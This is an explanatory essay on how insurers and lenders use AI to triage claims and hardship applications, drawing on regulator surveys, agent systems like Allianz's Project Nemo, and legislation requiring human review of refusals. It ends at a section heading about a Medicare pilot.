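# AI triage of insurance, disability and hardship claims: who is accountable when software influences access to money

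## How claims and hardship applications are handled, and where software comes in

AI triage is the use of software to sort requests for money by urgency, complexity, suspected fraud or expected cost, so that some move quickly and others wait for closer attention. Insurers use it for claims, and lenders have begun to use related tools for borrowers struggling with repayments. The software often does not make the formal decision. A claims officer, doctor or bank employee still signs the letter, but by then the software may have affected how soon that person opened the file, which documents they saw first, and whether a fraud investigator reviewed it before they did. It is much harder to say who is accountable for this sorting than for the signed decision.

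An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy, such as for a flooded kitchen, a dented car or a hospital bill. In health insurance, much of the conflict arises before a claim, at prior authorisation, when a doctor asks the insurer to agree to a treatment before the patient has it. In a presentation to US state legislators, Carroll (2025) cited a survey of patients whose insurer had denied a health claim. Of these patients, 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% reported a decline in health, and 55% reported paying more for care than they had expected. These figures cover denials in general, whether or not software played a part.

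People who are too ill or injured to work can file a disability income claim to have an insurer replace part of their wages. Short-term cover pays benefits for weeks or months, and long-term cover pays them for years. Wages have usually stopped before benefits start, so a delay can mean missed rent even if the insurer later pays in full. Long-term claims stay open, and the insurer can stop paying someone whose claim it accepted long ago.

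A hardship application, which Australian law calls a hardship notice, asks a lender to change the repayments on a loan, for instance by pausing or reducing them. The lender pays nothing out, but arrears can grow while the borrower waits, and a rejection can lead to default and, if the loan is a mortgage, to the loss of the home.

### One claim from intake to appeal

A warehouse worker who injures her back might claim on her long-term disability cover. Most public evidence about claims software comes from health and property insurers, but their claims go through much the same steps as hers.

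At intake the claimant sends a form, her employer confirms her job and pay, and her doctor supplies records. Software can read the scanned documents, pull out names, dates and diagnoses, and open a file. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services and consumer credit, found in *Beware the gap* (2024) that firms used deep learning mostly for this kind of reading, to speed up loan, insurance and other form-heavy work.

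Next comes a completeness check, which produces a list of what is missing. US state insurance regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* quotes one insurer that was exploring AI tools to judge whether medical records were complete. An error at this step doesn't deny a claim, but it can pause one that was ready to proceed.

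The eligibility check determines whether the policy was in force and covered the event. Of the 76 insurers in the NAIC survey that sell individual medical policies, 20 were using, planning to use or exploring AI for this check, including 10 that had it running.

Routing determines who handles the file and when. The software may produce a queue position, a complexity grade or the name of a suitable handler. It may also pick out claims for straight-through processing, in which a claim goes from receipt to payment without a person working on it. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 44 US home insurers were using models for claims triage. In the earlier survey of motor insurers, 58 used them to decide how to assign claims. In disability insurance, EvolutionIQ sells software that points examiners to particular open claims.

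Whether a claim is investigated usually depends on a fraud score. If the score is high, the software refers the case to a person for closer review. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 38 of the same 76 health insurers were using, planning or exploring AI to detect and refer suspect claims, and 29 to decide automatically on claims that looked clean. Fraud screening can therefore speed up some payments and delay others. It can also use data from outside the claim form. Gaffney found 24 home insurers using social network data for fraud detection.

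Then someone has to assess the claim. For the warehouse worker, the central questions are what she can still do and how long she will be unable to work, so software can help by summarizing her medical records and predicting the length of her absence. The best-known tool that predicts a duration is nH Predict, which health insurers use to forecast how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Property insurers need to know how much to pay instead. Gaffney counted 36 home insurers using models to evaluate photographs of damage but only 2 using them to set settlement amounts, compared with 50 motor insurers that did so.

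Software can recommend a decision, approve a request automatically or refuse it automatically. In the individual medical market, 29 insurers were using AI to review prior authorisation requests for approval, and 4 were using it to review them for denial. One insurer told NAIC that its model either approved a request or sent it to a person for normal review, and was not meant to deny anything. That design rules out automatic refusals, but people whose requests the software does not approve wait longer for a decision.

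Insurers can also use software around payment. Some health insurers were exploring models to identify claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment, and 44 home insurers used models for subrogation, which means recovering the cost of a claim from whoever caused the loss.

If the insurer refuses the claim, the worker can appeal. Software can draft the refusal letter and also help with the appeal. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that help doctors and hospitals identify which denials an insurer is most likely to reverse and then draft the appeal. ASIC found Australian firms using AI to triage complaints, so a customer who complains about how software sorted their case may have that complaint sorted by software too.

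A hardship application follows a similar process but uses different documents. The borrower explains what has changed and lists their income, expenses and debts. The lender checks the account, works out what the borrower can afford, and either offers an arrangement or declines the application.

### Rules, trained models and agents

Three kinds of software can produce these outputs. The oldest is a set of fixed rules written by people, which always gives the same result for the same facts. Cigna's PxDx, which checks the procedure on a bill against a list of accepted diagnoses, works this way. AI adoption figures can miss this kind of software. NAIC's health survey leaves out scorecards that map a person's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules, so an insurer could use such rules to refuse claims and still be counted as not using AI.

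A trained model gets its rules from past cases. Training on many old claims labelled fraudulent or genuine finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups, and the model uses these to score each new claim. *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz* describes a deployed example, Incognito, which the insurer uses to detect fraud. Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions can repeat old denials because training counts them as correct.

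The score has no effect on a claim until the firm sets a threshold. ASIC describes fraud models that work this way, in which a person reviews the cases that score above a defined level. If an insurer refers every claim that scores above 80 out of 100 to an investigator and then lowers the threshold to 60, more people will wait for an investigation even though the model has not changed. Any account of responsibility has to include the person who set the threshold as well as the people who built the model.

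Language models, the third kind, produce text. In 2024, according to Allianz, the company launched an assistant for motor claims in Austria that claims handlers can ask about a case. An agent can also act on a task, planning the steps and carrying them out, often alongside other agents. The rating agency AM Best made similar distinctions at an NAIC meeting in August 2026. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* reports that AM Best separated AI into predictive AI, which scores and ranks, generative AI, which summarises and drafts, and agentic AI.

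The most fully described agent system in claims is Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025. It handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer who loses 250 dollars' worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files online. A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent confirms that her policy includes food spoilage, and a weather agent confirms that a matching storm took place. A fraud agent checks for warning signs, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent summarizes the other agents' findings for a claims professional, who receives the file less than five minutes after the customer submits it and makes the payment decision.

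Such claims used to take four days or more because staff were busy with worse losses after a storm. Allianz says the system cut processing and settlement time by 80%. These claims suit automation because the sums are small, the facts are easy to check, and the customers mostly want speed. Allianz states that it never automates the payout decision, but the reviewer works from a summary that the system wrote. Allianz's account omits the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject) and what happens to a claim that the fraud agent flags. In a later statement announcing an industry award in April, Allianz Australia (2026) was a little more guarded about the system's scale, describing it as piloted in Australia and writing of its "potential" to reduce processing times.

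Allianz is exploring the same design for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage. By January 2026 it was also citing rapid payment of pet insurance invoices and a voice assistant that triages roadside calls by putting urgent ones first. Its Australian competitor Suncorp is also planning a multi-agent approach and has begun work on changing its customer service and claim lodgement, according to iTnews' *Suncorp turns to multi-agent AI for business transformation*.

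### How many firms use it

NAIC's surveys are the best source on adoption by line of insurance, as long as one distinguishes systems in use from planned ones. The table combines the regulators' figures with totals that Cole, Fier and Marzen compiled in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (2026).

| Line | Survey year | Firms answering | Use, plan or explore AI anywhere | Use AI in claims | Use, plan or explore AI in claims |
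|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private motor | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 70% | 80% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 54% | 60% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | no figure | no figure |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 33% | 54% |

Of the 93 health insurers, 84% were already using AI somewhere in the business, but only 31 (33%) were using it in claims adjudication, the step at which the insurer decides what to pay. Although 33% is the right figure for current use, other sources give higher ones. Humphreys gives 62% in production, which matches 31 of the 50 firms that use AI in adjudication or plan to. Mello and colleagues write that 44% reported using it, which matches the 31 plus another 10 that expected to start within a year.

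The figures for the different lines of insurance are not strictly comparable, because the health and life surveys counted generalised linear models, a long-established statistical technique, as AI, while the motor and home surveys did not. The motor figures are also five years old and probably well below current use. None of the four surveys covers disability income insurance, so there is no comparable count for claims like the warehouse worker's.

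Industry surveys from 2026 are more recent but less detailed. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* that Moody's found two-thirds of insurers and brokers have AI in production across core operations. AM Best surveyed more than 150 insurers and managing general agents and found that 41% actively use AI across core business areas. Insurance Journal (2026) lists claims among the areas where live use is most evident, along with IT, administration and underwriting. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap between the Moody's and AM Best figures, and neither figure measures triage separately.

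Outside suppliers build or run much of the software. Among the 78 health insurers using AI, 43 developed it in-house with third-party components and 12 relied on a third party altogether. One respondent told NAIC that it did not use AI but that some of its contracted vendors did. That distinction matters little to a patient whose request goes through one of those vendors, and it suggests that the counts of non-users may be a little high.

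In Australia, ASIC counted 624 AI uses that affected consumers at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. The data are from December 2023 and now out of date, and a fifth of those uses were still in development at the time. Common uses among insurers included claims triage and "decision engines" to support claims staff, while automating part of the claims decision was only emerging. ASIC also found that governance lagged behind AI use at two of the firms. Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues (2025) still relied on ASIC's count in *AI for better insurance*, a study for the Insurance Council of Australia. Based on workshops with the industry, they judged adoption of automated claims processing and triage over the past year to be "medium to high".

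Much less is known about how software is used in hardship cases. ASIC found firms using generative AI to summarise calls and letters, partly to identify customers in hardship, and a few using or developing tools to catch signs of hardship that staff had missed in conversation. Some lenders used models to monitor existing borrowers and shape collection strategies, and others were developing models to decide whom to contact first. ASIC's list of key uses includes no model that assesses hardship applications, but the list dates from 2023 and lenders may have one now. A tool that spots a struggling borrower early could do a lot of good, but only if the lender responds by offering help rather than by trying to collect the debt sooner.

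### Four views of accountability

People who accept these facts still disagree about what firms should have to do. Some think existing duties are enough, because insurers and lenders already owe their customers fair and timely handling and are accountable for failures whatever tools they use. Others would let software approve requests but require a qualified person to make every refusal. A third group wants firms and regulators to test and supervise the system itself, since skewed sorting may not show up in any single file. A fourth group thinks applicants need a right to know that software influenced their case and a practical way to contest the result.

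## The view that existing duties on the firm are enough

If an insurer wrongly stops the warehouse worker's disability benefits, it owes her the same money whether an examiner or a model misread her medical records. People who think existing duties are enough therefore favour technology neutrality, meaning law that puts the same duty on a firm whether a person or software does the work. They argue that if the firm already answers for the result, a separate rule for AI mostly adds costs, which customers bear through slower payments or more expensive cover.

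US insurers made this argument against a Florida bill that would have required a qualified person to make every claim denial. Paul Martin of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told state legislators that "the insurance company is always responsible", whether the platform is AI or human. *Insurance laws will protect us from AI decision making, experts tell panel* (Hurtibise, 2025) also reports that Hillary Cassel, a legislator who had sponsored an earlier bill, asked which Florida law stopped an insurer from denying a claim on the basis of AI alone. The industry's witnesses did not directly answer. On the neutral view no such law is needed, because the legality of a denial doesn't depend on the method behind it, though this won't satisfy anyone who thinks the method matters.

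Australian banks hold a similar view. In *Automated Decision Making and AI Regulation* (2022), the Australian Banking Association asks the government to simplify existing laws rather than write new ones for AI. It also asks for legislation that is "neutral as to whether a human or technology is used" to make a decision. This neutrality can widen automation as well as protect it from new rules, because where a statute assumes that a person decides, a neutral amendment would let software decide instead. In October 2026 the association urged a parliamentary inquiry to back a framework that manages risk while giving businesses the confidence to deploy AI at scale.

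The clearest supporter of this view among regulators is the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. It says, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." It relies mainly on accountability rules for senior managers and on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to design products around customers' needs, communicate in a way customers can understand, and support them properly.

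In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that duties framed around outcomes stay the same when technology changes, so firms know what regulators expect when they adopt something new. He added that "technology agnostic is not technology blind" and that regulators could change course if AI created a risk that called for it.

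David Geale, an FCA executive director, said supervisors ask what a firm designed a product to do, what controls it has and whether the outcomes match, rather than examining individual models. They also watch complaints and ombudsman cases for problems. When the committee's chair asked about bad data getting into a model, Geale conceded that the FCA would not expect to spot it and would look for odd outcomes instead. In claims, that method should pick up a sudden rise in refusals. It is worse at detecting delays, since a claimant who waits three extra weeks because of a fraud flag may never learn of the flag and so have nothing specific to complain about.

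Australian general insurers hold a softer version of the view. Andrew Hall, chief executive of the Insurance Council of Australia, warned in his foreword to the study by Bratanova and colleagues that AI without proper governance could bring bias and limited transparency. He committed insurers to working with government on "fit-for-purpose guardrails". The study calls the existing frameworks for responsible AI "already comprehensive", yet it recommends regular audits, explainable models and transparent reporting. It also cites Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, as a failure of oversight and transparency. Insurers who accept all this concede that present practice needs to improve, but hold that firms can improve it without a new statute.

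### Faster payment and steadier judgement

Much of the case against new rules is that they would slow claims down. Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told Florida legislators that limits on AI could slow claims and that AI can reduce errors, Insurance Journal reported. WUSF (2025) reported that his association and two Florida insurance groups opposed the legislation, saying state law already dealt with fair claims handling. In WINK News' *AI in Florida insurance new bill demands human review* (2025), Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute said an earlier version of the bill answered "a problem that doesn't exist". He predicted slower and more expensive claims processing but gave no figure for either. He also said the extra review would apply when an insurer denies a claim. Insurers could therefore still pay good claims automatically, and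 most of the delay would affect claims they were about to refuse.

It is also hard to show that the promised savings reach customers. Thomas Koval, a former insurance executive, told the Florida hearing that efficiency from AI would reduce premiums. According to Hurtibise, only 19 of 90 companies in the state had lowered their average cost to policyholders between January and May 2025. Storms, lawsuits and competition also affect premiums, so this doesn't rule out savings from AI, but legislators had little except a forecast to weigh against the bill.

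Aviva's results are better evidence on speed than Allianz's gains on spoiled-food claims, because deciding who is liable after an accident is much harder than checking whether the power went out. Aviva, the UK's largest general insurer, built more than 80 AI models for its claims operation with help from the consultancy McKinsey. The cost of settling claims had been rising much faster than consumer prices across the industry, and Aviva wanted to improve every step from the first report of a loss to the final settlement. McKinsey reports that the average time to assess liability in complex cases fell by 23 days, routing accuracy improved by 30%, and customer complaints fell by 65%.

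However, McKinsey did the work and had an interest in presenting it well. Its account doesn't explain how Aviva measured routing accuracy. Aviva also gave staff more than 40,000 hours of training and changed how its teams worked, so the results can't be credited to the models alone. The results also don't separate claimants whom Aviva paid from those it refused. Total complaints can fall steeply while outcomes get worse for a small group, such as people whom a fraud model wrongly sends to an investigator.

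Aviva sends claims that involve personal injury to a person by default, and customers can move between digital and human handling. The company chose to do this, which fits the view that firms need no special rule. But it reports its large gains with people still handling the more sensitive cases, which complicates the argument that human involvement slows claims down. A rule requiring insurers to keep people on such cases might therefore cost less than they fear.

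People are also far less consistent than firms suppose, which matters for any rule that treats a human decision as the safe one. The best-known evidence is in *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, where "noise" means unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Kahneman told the marketing magazine Contagious that, while consulting for a large insurance company, he had many underwriters put dollar values on the same realistic cases. He also asked executives how far apart two randomly chosen underwriters would be, and they expected a difference of about 10%.

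The median difference was 55%. Claims adjusters did little better. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 43% when they set payouts for identical claims. If one adjuster values a claim at $8,000 and another at $12,400, the $4,400 gap is 43% of the average of the two figures. A claimant could gain or lose thousands of dollars depending on which adjuster handled the claim. The same researchers later asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was again 10%.

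This is strong evidence against assuming that a person's decision is a reliable standard for judging software. If regulators test a model for unexplained differences between similar claimants, it is fair to ask why they don't test claims staff the same way. But the audit measured disagreement, not error, because nobody established the correct value of each claim. A model that gave every claimant the same unfairly low figure would have shown no noise. Software also improves consistency only if it sets the value, which is far more common at US motor insurers than at home insurers. If it only decides which adjuster gets the file, two adjusters' valuations can still be 43% apart.

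### Who answers for an error

Suppose the warehouse worker's insurer buys a model that predicts how long people will be off work. The model wrongly forecasts that she will recover in eight weeks, the examiner accepts the forecast, and the insurer stops her benefits. Her first remedy is against the insurer, because it promised to pay her and the model's supplier made her no promise. She has to show that she was still too ill to work under the terms of the policy, not that the model was defective.

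Insurance law adds a duty of good faith, which obliges the insurer to deal fairly with a claimant while it decides her claim. Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 puts a duty of utmost good faith into most policies. Many US states let policyholders sue over bad-faith handling and recover more than the unpaid benefit. But federal benefits law blocks those suits for most disability cover that private employers provide. The insurer is still responsible for its decision, but an American worker with cover through her job could usually recover only the benefits and perhaps her legal costs, not damages for the harm caused by months without income.

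Regulators can act even if she never sues. An Australian insurer needs a licence to handle claims and must handle them "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Lenders have a matching duty under their credit licences and generally have 21 days to respond to a hardship notice. These duties apply whether a failure is caused by a lost email, an untrained employee or a faulty model, so ASIC could take Westpac to court over hardship notices without an AI statute.

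Some countries go further and make named executives answer for parts of the business. Under the UK's senior managers regime, each senior manager at a bank or insurer has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Geale told the Treasury Committee that "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime", and that this could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit. He also told MPs that the framework could cover AI without a new senior manager role, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

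Under the regime, regulators can penalise a manager who failed to oversee a supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer at TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system and many lost access to their accounts. A company in the bank's parent group had done much of the technical work, and the regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed that supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but the same duty would apply to an executive who bought a claims model without checking that the supplier could run it safely.

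Australia's Financial Accountability Regime works in a similar way and has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers since March 2025. Its rules make named senior executives responsible for claims handling at insurers and hardship arrangements at banks. Those executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial services and credit law, and they can lose deferred pay or face disqualification if they don't. This fits claims and hardship triage well, since one identifiable person is accountable for the whole process. But the regime doesn't cover non-bank lenders, including Resimac, which ASIC has also taken to court over hardship notices.

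Holding a named executive accountable only works if that person knows what they are answering for. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that UK regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee wanted practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on an AI system. In July the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the accountability regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of existing powers.

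The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came six days later and gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's work with firms. It creates no new requirements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the guidance covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product, including tools that only support staff decisions. An insurer therefore can't treat a fraud score as outside the guidance because an employee signs the refusal. In an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, and these too were mostly used to support decisions that people make.

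According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), senior managers don't have to understand every technical detail of the AI in their area, but they must know enough to oversee and challenge it. The FCA found that some firms had deployed tools before deciding who would govern them. As a result, National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports, staff had no clear route for raising risks when they emerged, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the FCA's findings shed little light on what it expects of firms. That criticism seems fair, especially on the reasonable-steps test. A head of claims can learn from the guidance that they must oversee a triage model, but they have to judge for themselves how much testing would protect them if the model went wrong.

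Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. This looks like a sensible way to keep firms' existing duties effective, and it shows that a regulator can require firms to report more about AI without writing a separate AI rulebook.

### Suppliers, AI developers and secrecy

Once the insurer has paid the warehouse worker what it owes her, it may try to recover the loss from the model's supplier. Their contract governs that dispute, and software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often based on the customer's fees. Suppose a supplier charges £400,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If a faulty update then costs the insurer £3 million in compensation to claimants, the insurer bears £2.6 million of it even if the fault was entirely the supplier's. Claimants can still collect the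 full amount from the insurer, but the supplier, which was best placed to prevent the error, pays only a small part of the cost.

Firms can bargain for more than money. According to Mondaq, the FCA suggests that they consider stronger contractual rights to advance notice of model updates, and that they plan how to leave a supplier they depend on. Notice is especially valuable in claims triage because a new version of a model can give the same claims higher fraud scores. An insurer that keeps the same threshold may then send many more people to investigators and, if it doesn't know about the update, mistake the increase for a rise in fraud.

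The supplier may have built its product on a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and these developers set their own conditions. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists insurance claims, coverage decisions, loan approvals and judgements of creditworthiness as high-risk uses. Where the output reaches consumers, a qualified professional must review it before it becomes final, and the firm must disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in insurance, financial activities or credit without human review.

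On paper, these terms are stricter than the law that many insurers and lenders work under. They are not technology-neutral, since they don't bind an insurer that refuses claims using fixed rules or a model it trained itself. It is also unclear how far they cover triage. A ranking that only claims staff see may not count as output that reaches consumers, and putting a claim at the back of a queue may not count as a decision. The developer can cut off a customer that breaks the terms, but only if it finds out. The claimant is not a party to the contract and generally can't enforce it.

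Supplier secrecy is a harder problem for the view that the firm's own duties are enough. A supplier may treat its data, its features and how its model works as trade secrets. If the warehouse worker asks why the model predicted she would recover in eight weeks, the insurer may only be able to give her the number. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of managers in a joint survey with the FCA felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used. He thought this might be most difficult with third-party models. After engaging with around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

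Defenders of existing duties can reasonably reply that the insurer chose the supplier and should lose the dispute if it can't justify a refusal. An insurer that expects to lose will demand better documentation or buy from someone else. This should work when a large insurer has several suppliers to choose from and the claimant challenges a clear refusal. A small insurer has less bargaining power. And where the software has only delayed a claim, the claimant may not know there is anything to explain, so the insurer loses nothing by being unable to explain it and has little reason to press the supplier.

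Regulators could avoid the problem by dealing with suppliers directly, and in 2026 they began to do so to a limited extent. In July, the UK government designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 have since joined them. The Bank of England and the two financial regulators jointly oversee only those services whose failure could disrupt the financial system. This oversight guards against outages but won't show whether a claims model treats people fairly. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes that firms also remain responsible for checking and managing their own suppliers.

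US state regulators came closer to what claimants would need with a 2025 draft, NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*. It would give regulators access to suppliers' data and models while protecting the suppliers' intellectual property, and it covered claims and fraud detection as well as pricing. The life insurers' trade group ACLI objected that the draft did not clearly identify the regulatory gap it was meant to fill. ACLI proposed voluntary registration for suppliers and pointed out that insurers would still have to check the models themselves.

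Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the NAIC working group was considering comments that might narrow the registration requirements. The text NAIC (2026) released for comment in July covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. Suppliers would give regulators, on request, model documentation, validation and bias test results, and change logs, and a registry would list which insurers had bought which models. The text does not cover suppliers whose models only rank or flag claims. To examine such a model, regulators would have to ask the insurer, which can hand over only what its contract entitles it to see.

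## The view that a qualified person must make every refusal

Insurers' existing duties mostly apply after an insurer has refused a claim and someone has complained. Some legislators, physicians' groups and patient advocates want to intervene earlier, by requiring a qualified person to make every refusal. Software could still read the file, recommend an outcome and approve the request, but it could not refuse it.

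This asymmetry follows from who bears the loss from a mistake. If software wrongly pays a $2,000 claim, the insurer spreads the loss over all its policyholders. If it wrongly refuses a valid $2,000 claim, one household has to find the money or go without the repair or treatment. That household must also get the error corrected, sometimes while someone in it is ill.

Supporters also argue that a model often lacks the facts that matter most in a case. For example, the forecast that the warehouse worker would recover in eight weeks might be the median for her diagnosis, in which case half of such patients take longer. Her surgeon's notes may explain why she is one of them, and a person who reads the notes can act on that. Tanya Spirtos, then president of the California Medical Association, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that AI "should never replace the expertise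 and compassion of a trained physician".

A person can also answer questions about a refusal. If an examiner stops the worker's benefits, the worker's lawyer can ask which records the examiner read and why the surgeon's letter counted for so little. Nobody can question a supplier's secret model this way. A doctor who signs refusals without reading them also risks losing their medical licence.

Doctors and hospitals have a financial interest in this view, since they get paid when insurers approve. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why the campaign has gone furthest in health insurance. A more serious problem for supporters is the evidence that claims adjusters disagree widely about identical cases, which they can't answer by claiming that people are more accurate. Their better reply is that a person who has studied the file can explain and reconsider a decision. This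 only helps if the person has actually studied it, and experiments on reviewers give some reason to doubt that they will.

### What the wording requires

Suppose an insurer's model recommends refusing back surgery, and a doctor employed by the insurer looks at the recommendation for ten seconds and clicks "agree". Whether the refusal is lawful depends on the exact wording of the statute.

The weakest common wording forbids an insurer to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, takes this form, and Mondaq (2026) describes Maryland's in the same terms. Both cover decisions to delay or modify care as well as to deny it. Such a rule clearly stops fully automatic refusals, but it may not stop much else, because the insurer in the example could argue that the doctor's click was a second basis.

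Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may determine medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment (DLA Piper, *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers*, 2024). That professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances (statute reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). A refusal approved in ten seconds would be hard to defend under this wording. The statute also bars insurers from using a tool that relies only on data about groups of patients.

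SB 1120 applies to decisions about medical necessity, so it doesn't require a doctor when software finds that a policy has lapsed. California's insurance code uses "disability insurers", a term that appears in the bill, for companies that sell health cover, and the relevant section applies to those that pay hospital, medical or surgical expenses. The warehouse worker's claim for lost wages therefore falls outside it.

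Arizona comes closest to requiring a review that is independent of the software. Under its HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, a medical director must "individually review" each refusal of prior authorisation, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". But a director who may not rely "solely" on the model's recommendation can still read it before opening the patient's records. A stricter law would make reviewers record their own view before they see the model's.

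In March 2026, according to Mondaq, Indiana passed a bill on a less obvious kind of refusal called downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. The bill bars insurers from using automated systems to downcode on grounds of medical necessity unless a person reviews the patient's record.

The federal government has its own rule for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many Americans choose within Medicare, the public health programme for older and some disabled people. Since January 2024, these plans have had to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances, and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, applied this rule to software in guidance the following month. A plan may use an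 algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it may not end the care because of that prediction alone. The guidance closely matches what tools like nH Predict do. It still allows a plan to use the prediction to choose which patients' care to re-examine, and when.

Much of this predates the argument about AI. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1120, state law already required licensed professionals to make medical necessity decisions. The 2024 law made clear that an insurer couldn't avoid the requirement by giving the work to software. India's insurance regulator reached a similar result without writing a rule about AI. Since 2024, insurers there have needed approval from their product management committee or a three-member claims review committee to reject a health claim on any ground, including a lapsed policy. But this gives the claimant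 a committee to question rather than one named person, and a committee with hundreds of rejections to approve may not read many of them closely.

### Florida's bill for every kind of claim

Florida came close to extending the idea well beyond health insurance. Its first attempt was a 2025 Senate bill by Jennifer Bradley, who described human judgement as a check on inaccuracy and bias (WUSF, *Florida Senate looks into AI's influence on insurance decisions*, 2025). The bill died in committee that June (Florida Senate, *CS/SB 794*, 2025).

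Hillary Cassel then sponsored HB 527 in the House. She told a committee that "no Floridian should ever have a claim denied based solely on an automated output" (Saunders, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*, 2025). She also said that the December 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, had partly prompted the bill (Insurance Journal, *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials*, 2025).

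AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026), from the business lobby Associated Industries of Florida, summarises the version of the bill that reached the House floor, which covered insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations. Before any refusal, a qualified person would have had to review the claim independently, apply the policy's terms and confirm any AI recommendation. The refusal letter would have included contact details and a statement that AI was not the only factor.

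The state's hospital and medical associations supported the bill. Insurers opposed it, citing delay and existing law, and AIF added that the bill's requirements for manual review, documentation and disclosure would reduce the efficiency AI is meant to offer and could raise costs for Florida businesses. Michael Yaworsky, the state's insurance commissioner, wanted insurers to disclose their use of AI, submit to audits and have someone available who understood the system, but Saunders notes that he did not ask for a human decision on every refusal.

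The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026. It died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later, as the session ended, and Bradley's companion bill died in another committee the same day (Florida Senate, 2026).

The cost of such a law would depend mainly on what counts as a refusal. An insurer might receive 100,000 claims a year and refuse 8,000 outright. If each review took half an hour and staff cost $60 an hour, the reviews would cost $240,000 a year, or $2.40 per claim received. That is a modest sum, and the insurer probably already pays people to look at many of those files.

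But Florida's bill also covered refusing "any portion of a claim" and reducing a payment. In property and motor insurance, people often receive less than they asked for because the insurer values the damage lower than the repairer does. If half of the 100,000 claimants received less than they claimed, the same half-hour review would cost $1.5 million, or $15 a claim. It would also end straight-through processing for a driver who would accept $1,900 today on a $2,000 estimate. The insurers' objection is serious here, but a legislature could meet much of it by exempting small reductions, or by letting the insurer pay the undisputed amount at once while a person reviews the rest.

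### WISeR, a Medicare pilot built on the same asymmetry

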